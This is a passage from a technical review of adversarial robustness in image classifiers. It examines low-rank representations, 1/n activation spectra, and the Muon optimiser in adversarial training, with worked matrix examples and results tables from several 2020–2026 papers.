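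Their comparison with methods that act on the weights is more directly relevant to singular values. In the 50-layer network at 8/255, spectral normalisation, which controls only the largest singular value, gave 43.8%. Stable rank normalisation, which also makes the spectrum less flat, gave 37.6%, and pruning gave 14.5%. At 20/255 the first two were nearly equal, at 18.1% and 18.4%. These results provide no evidence that lowering the rank of the weights adds robustness once the spectral norm is controlled, although the attack was the same weak one.

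Low rank has a firmer role when it describes the data. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, use the fact that natural images lie close to low-dimensional subspaces to improve on the guarantees of randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations within such a representation, they convert an $\ell_2$ guarantee using the $\infty \to 2$ norm of a matrix $P$,

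$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 1}\|P\delta\|_2.$$

For the identity on a CIFAR-10 image, this norm is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, the same factor that shrank the $\ell_\infty$ certificates of orthogonal networks. A representation with a smaller norm loses less when an $\ell_2$ certificate is converted to an $\ell_\infty$ one. The benefit comes from discarding perturbations outside the subspace, which a square orthogonal layer would preserve at full length. A designer could also put such a projection in front of orthogonal layers.

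### Activations whose variance falls as 1/n

Some spectra decay gradually, which places them between a flat spectrum and a low-rank one. Stringer and colleagues found such a spectrum in the mouse visual cortex. They recorded about 10,000 neurons while showing mice large sets of images, then split the variation in the neurons' activity into perpendicular components. The variance of the $n$th largest component was roughly proportional to $1/n$. They conjectured that this decay balances detail against robustness, because a slower decay would let tiny changes in the image cause abrupt changes in the activity.

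In 2020, *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, by Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, tested the conjecture in artificial networks. They added a penalty that pulls the variances of a layer's activations towards a $1/n$ sequence from the tenth component on, so that the tenth component should have ten times the variance of the hundredth. They trained small networks on MNIST, with three random seeds each, and attacked them with FGSM and 40 steps of PGD.

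With one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the $1/n$ network was clearly more robust than the ordinary one under both attacks. It also spread its activity over many more dimensions, so the penalty made the spectrum flatter than ordinary training did. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, the penalty helped only when applied to every layer. In a convolutional network, applying it to the last hidden layer worked about as well as applying it to all of them.

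Nassar and colleagues tested a completely flat spectrum by whitening the second hidden layer, transforming its activations so that every component has the same variance. The fully connected network became less robust than the ordinary one, and a $1/n$ penalty on the next layer didn't restore its robustness. The only exponent they trained with was 1. The ordinary single-layer network has a steeper spectrum for comparison, but no experiment varied the rate of decay step by step, so $1/n$ may not be the best rate.

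The failure of whitening isn't evidence against orthogonal weights, because whitening equalizes the variances of the activations, not the singular values of the weights. Suppose the activations entering a layer have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 along two perpendicular directions. A square orthogonal matrix leaves these values unchanged. To make them equal, the layer needs a matrix such as diag(1, 10), which has a condition number of 10 and magnifies an attacker's perturbation tenfold along the second direction. Whitening such activations therefore requires unequal singular values, and it can also raise the spectral norm.

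Nassar and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the gradient with respect to the input. These networks were more robust to adversarial attacks than the $1/n$ networks, yet the variances of their activations didn't follow $1/n$. When the images had random noise instead of adversarial perturbations, convolutional networks did better with the $1/n$ penalty than with the gradient penalty.

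## Orthogonalised training updates

Muon is an optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes. It evens out the singular values of each change but not those of the weights. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it usually produces more robust networks than AdamW, a widely used optimiser. It also outperforms plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on wide convolutional networks, but mostly does worse than SGD on vision transformers. In the one network where researchers compared condition numbers, Muon's weights were no better conditioned than SGD's.

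### One Muon update

For each weight matrix $W$, Muon keeps a running sum $M$ of recent gradients and applies

$$W \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,W - \eta\,U,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $U$ is the orthogonal matrix nearest to $M$. If $M = P\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, then $U = PV^\top$. The singular directions stay the same and every non-zero singular value becomes 1.

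Computing this decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates $U$ by Newton–Schulz iteration. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that divides $M$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then repeatedly replaces the result $X$ by $\tfrac32 X - \tfrac12 XX^\top X$. This is the Björck–Bowie step that Anil and colleagues applied to weights, but Muon applies it to the update.

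Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are 3 and 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ makes them 0.949 and 0.316. Five iterations take the smaller value to 0.459, 0.640, 0.829, 0.958 and 0.997, and the larger one is almost exactly 1 after two. The result is close to

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now let $W$ be the identity matrix, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay. The update gives

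$$W - 0.1\,U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are 1.1 and 0.9. One perfectly flat update has raised the condition number from 1 to 1.22. Gradient descent would have subtracted $0.1\,M$ instead, giving 1.1 and 0.7, because it moves three times as far along the dominant direction.

Of all steps within a given spectral norm limit, Muon's lowers the loss the most to first order. By this estimate, subtracting $0.1\,U$ lowers the loss by $0.1 \times (3+1) = 0.4$, while subtracting the gradient scaled to the same spectral norm lowers it by 0.33.

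For convolutions, Muon normally equalises the singular values of the update to the reshaped kernel, as Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026) note in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*. The corresponding change to the full convolution operator can still have unequal singular values.

### Muon in adversarial training

Yan and colleagues trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs: the residual network PreActResNet-18, two wide residual networks (WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20) and two vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L). They generated the training perturbations with APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack. They limited these perturbations to 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values.

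They compared Muon with SGD and AdamW, which scales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient. On two architectures they also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient after moving the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss.

The table gives the union accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained on a mixture of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. Union accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all three attack types. The first figure in each cell is for the selected "best" checkpoint and the second is for the end of training. The last row is a smaller trial on ImageNet.

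| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 40.37 / 35.07 | 36.53 / 32.38 | 39.27 / 37.83 | – |
| WRN-34-10 | 37.74 / 31.36 | 37.15 / 34.99 | 37.89 / 37.09 | 40.64 / 40.52 |
| WRN-34-20 | 36.51 / 33.26 | 34.65 / 34.63 | 39.15 / 11.10 | – |
| ViT-B | 29.62 / 24.80 | 12.02 / 13.53 | 27.03 / 19.15 | 28.04 / 28.99 |
| ViT-L | 32.50 / 26.64 | 11.23 / 10.59 | 28.18 / 21.64 | – |
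| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20.17 / 7.76 | 2.49 / 6.35 | 16.21 / 2.50 | – |

At the best checkpoint, Muon beats AdamW in every row. The margin is about 15 points or more on the transformers, where AdamW barely trains. Compared with SGD, Muon is a point worse on PreActResNet-18, tied on WRN-34-10, 2.6 points better on WRN-34-20, and worse on both transformers.

The 11.10% for WRN-34-20 comes from the $\ell_1$ attack alone, where accuracy fell from 47.68% between the two checkpoints. Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ fell by two points, and clean accuracy rose by ten. Yan and colleagues call this robust overfitting, a decline in robustness late in training, and recommend stopping early. A sharp drop under one attack type looks more like the catastrophic overfitting seen with one-step attacks, though they didn't test that explanation.

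The researchers tested 2,000 images on ImageNet. SGD could start at a learning rate of 1.0, whereas Muon and AdamW needed 0.0001. SGD did better, but the researchers don't take this as evidence that Muon fails at scale, because they had little computing time for tuning.

### The choice of checkpoint

Yan and colleagues chose the "best" checkpoint by its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy on a small validation subset, and acknowledge that this may bias the comparison. The effect is large for networks trained on other attacks. The next table gives the accuracy of wide networks trained on a single attack type and tested against that same type, again for the best and last checkpoints.

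| Network and attack | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 44.11 / 37.23 | 42.47 / 41.38 | 46.71 / 43.81 |
| WRN-34-20, $\ell_\infty$ | 41.12 / 39.17 | 42.59 / 40.91 | 46.58 / 46.76 |
| WRN-34-10, $\ell_1$ | 33.27 / 51.04 | 46.03 / 49.41 | 53.56 / 58.15 |
| WRN-34-20, $\ell_1$ | 37.74 / 54.45 | 47.44 / 50.30 | 60.19 / 59.95 |
| WRN-34-10, $\ell_2$ | 54.04 / 62.31 | 51.93 / 61.15 | 68.16 / 68.56 |
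| WRN-34-20, $\ell_2$ | 64.29 / 64.84 | 61.20 / 60.76 | 70.14 / 70.38 |

Under $\ell_1$ training, SGD's "best" checkpoints are about 17 points worse than its last ones, so Muon's lead of 20 points or more at the "best" checkpoints is mostly due to the selection rule. The best evidence for Muon is its lead over SGD at the end of training, which is 5.5 to 7.6 points in all six rows. On the transformers, SGD leads at the end of training in five cases out of six, by 3 to 10 points.

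Each figure comes from a single training run. The paper gives one starting learning rate, 1.0, for all the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, so some of Muon's lead over SGD could be because that rate suits Muon better.

Weak attacks are a less likely explanation for Muon's higher accuracy. Under 100 steps of PGD, the $\ell_\infty$-trained WRN-34-10 networks keep 49.4% accuracy with Muon and 46.5% with SGD. The paper also lists AutoAttack results of 46.71% for Muon, 44.11% for SGD and 42.47% for AdamW, which are identical to the figures in the table. Either the main results already came from AutoAttack or the listed AutoAttack results aren't a separate test.

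Yan and colleagues also tested adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network. On the $\ell_\infty$-trained WRN-34-20, Muon led SGD by 6.6 points under this attack and by 6.2 points on clean images, so the transfer test adds little evidence of extra robustness.

Across all four kinds of training on both architectures, SAM scored higher than Muon against the union of attacks in six of eight cases at the best checkpoint and seven of eight at the last. SAM needs two gradient calculations per step, but Muon took only 11% less time for $\ell_2$ training on WRN-34-10. SAM doesn't orthogonalise its updates, so equal singular values in the updates aren't necessary for gains of this size.

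### The weights that Muon produces

Yan and colleagues tracked the average condition number of the layers in PreActResNet-18 during training. It stayed at about 5 with Muon and was similar with SGD, but rose to about 50 with AdamW within 30 epochs. Muon and SGD also gave higher robust accuracy than AdamW. Yan and colleagues suggest that the balance of the singular values may matter more than their size.

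On PreActResNet-18, AdamW had the smallest spectral norms of the three optimisers but the lowest robustness, so small spectral norms alone didn't make that network robust. However, a correlation across only three optimisers is weak evidence, and AdamW also fitted the training data differently. In the wide network and ViT-B, AdamW had the largest spectral norms.

Orthogonalised updates also can't explain a condition number of 5, because SGD reaches it without them. Where Muon does better than SGD, it may be because Muon trains faster. On PreActResNet-18, Muon reached about 40% accuracy against the union within 10 to 15 epochs, when SGD was still at 25% to 35%, but SGD later caught up.

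### The spectral-norm ceiling

Yan and colleagues' main theorem limits how large Muon's weights can grow. If a matrix has spectral norm $w$, weight decay shrinks it to $(1-\eta\lambda)w$, and the update adds at most $\eta$. The norm therefore cannot increase once

$$(1-\eta\lambda)\,w + \eta = w, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w = \frac1\lambda.$$

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) had already given this argument in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, and credited the observation to Pethick and colleagues. The argument depends only on the largest singular value of the update, so an update of diag(1, 0) would give the same upper bound as an orthogonal one.

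The theorem is correct, but at the paper's weight decay of 0.0005 it limits the spectral norm to 2,000, or about 2,200 allowing for error in the Newton–Schulz iteration. The largest spectral norms that Yan and colleagues measured, across three architectures and three optimisers, ranged from about 1 to 55. Lowering the limit to 1 would require a weight decay of 1, which is 2,000 times their setting.

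For their transformers, adding up the learning rates gives a tighter upper bound than the theorem. Each idealised update changes a matrix by at most the learning rate in spectral norm. At the stated rates and batch size, the learning rates for all updates over the 100 epochs sum to about 14.5, so no matrix's spectral norm can grow by more than that.

Yan and colleagues apply the ceiling to the Lipschitz-margin certificate, which compares the margin with the product of the spectral norms. For a plain 18-layer network, that product is $2{,}000^{18}$, or about $2.6 \times 10^{59}$, so certifying an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 would take a margin of about $1.9 \times 10^{59}$. Even with a norm of only 3 per layer, the product would be about 390 million. The certificate is too weak to use in practice, and Yan and colleagues describe it as a structural statement, not a usable guarantee.

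### Perturbed weights and perturbed inputs

The subtitle of Zhong and colleagues' July 2026 paper is "Robustness under the Spectral Norm", but the perturbations it considers are changes to the weights. They extend SAM, which seeks weights $\theta$ with a low value of

$$\sup_{\|\epsilon\|\le 1} L(\theta + \rho\,\epsilon),$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\rho$ sets the size of the perturbation. Ordinary SAM measures $\epsilon$ by its Euclidean length. Zhong and colleagues measure each layer's part by its spectral norm, so the worst perturbation to first order is the gradient with all its singular values set to 1.

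If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the input $x$ of a layer with weights $W$, the output changes by $W\delta$. Adding $W\delta x^\top/\|x\|^2$ to the weights changes the output for $x$ by the same amount. But this matrix is fitted to one input, whereas SAM applies the same weight perturbation to a whole batch of images. Low loss under SAM's perturbations therefore doesn't guarantee low loss when an attacker can choose a different $\delta$ for every image.

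The main experiments measure accuracy without adversarial attacks, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. Combining the spectral perturbation with Muon raised a small vision transformer's accuracy from 74.95% to 80.23% on ImageNet and from 34.35% to 42.18% on ImageNet-R. Euclidean SAM with Muon gave nearly the same results, 79.97% and 41.68%.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tests random changes to the weights instead. It adds noise to the weights of a simple linear memory and finds the noise level at which the memory loses half of its stored facts. Memories trained with Muon tolerated more noise than those trained with gradient descent when they stored few facts for their size, but less when they stored many.

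### Muon without adversarial training

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested inputs with common corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather, rather than adversarial perturbations. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser. Muon had the highest average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images with both an 18-layer residual network and a small vision transformer, although SGD was slightly better on blur and digital corruptions with the residual network. Muon also gave the best predictions on text with typing errors.

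In the transformer's last layer, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. Ruan and colleagues don't report the Lipschitz constants needed to tell whether the larger margins make the network more robust to adversarial examples.

Muon's results were more mixed in Zhong and colleagues' baselines without SAM. On ImageNet-R, it beat AdamW with the vision transformer, 34.35% to 32.68%, but lost to SGD with a 50-layer residual network, 34.92% to 36.04%.

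Ruan and colleagues also prove that Muon gives larger margins than Adam at the same training loss in a one-layer model. Each class has a feature of strength $b$ that is its own and a feature of strength $a$ that it shares with the other classes in its group of $n$. The trained model separates groups more strongly than classes within a group, by a ratio of

$$\frac{\sqrt{a^2n+b^2}}{b}\ \text{ for Muon}, \qquad 1+\frac{an}{b}\ \text{ for Adam}.$$

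With $a = b = 1$ and $n = 100$, the ratios are about 10 and 101. The lower ratio gives the larger average margin at a given loss.

In this model, updates with equal non-zero singular values add up to weights with equal non-zero singular values, because the weights start at zero and the gradient's singular directions never change. In the 2×2 example, the weights started as the identity, and the same kind of update made their singular values less equal. Deep networks don't start with zero weights, and their gradients' singular directions change during training, so the theorem doesn't show that Muon makes their weights' singular values more equal.

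### Spectral caps combined with Muon

Newhouse and colleagues used Muon's known update size to keep weights under a much lower limit than weight decay provides. After each update, their spectral soft cap applies two polynomials in turn,

$$p_1(\sigma) = \sigma - \alpha\sigma^3, \qquad p_2(\sigma) = \sigma + \alpha\sigma^3,$$

to every singular value. This shrinks large values and barely changes small ones. They choose $\alpha$ from the learning rate so that the shrinkage at the limit cancels the most that an update can add.

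They also compared capping the singular values with making them equal. In small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 with Muon, three methods that cap the spectral norm came within one percentage point of the accuracy of a baseline with weight decay. Pushing all singular values towards 1 came within four points, but not within one. These networks used ReLU, so this isn't the setting that most favours orthogonal weights.

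Newhouse and colleagues adversarially tested two of the CIFAR-10 networks, each with about 45% clean accuracy. The network trained using Muon with the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained using AdamW with weight decay. On 2,000 test images, the capped network kept higher accuracy as the $\ell_2$ budget grew.

Those bounds measure the root mean square of the changes, not their Euclidean length. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, multiplying by $\sqrt{10/3072}$ converts them to Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. This 500-fold difference is enough to explain the result without any contribution from equal singular values. The test also changed the optimiser and the weight constraint together, so it can't isolate Muon's contribution.

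Enforcing such a bound can make larger transformers much less accurate. Newhouse and colleagues replaced each residual sum with a weighted average and rescaled the attention layers, which have no global Lipschitz constant in their usual form. With a bound of 10, their 145-million-parameter transformer correctly predicted the next token of internet text 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to loosen the caps, which raised the bound to $10^{264}$. On one batch of text, the looser network's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so its bound is probably far above its actual sensitivity.
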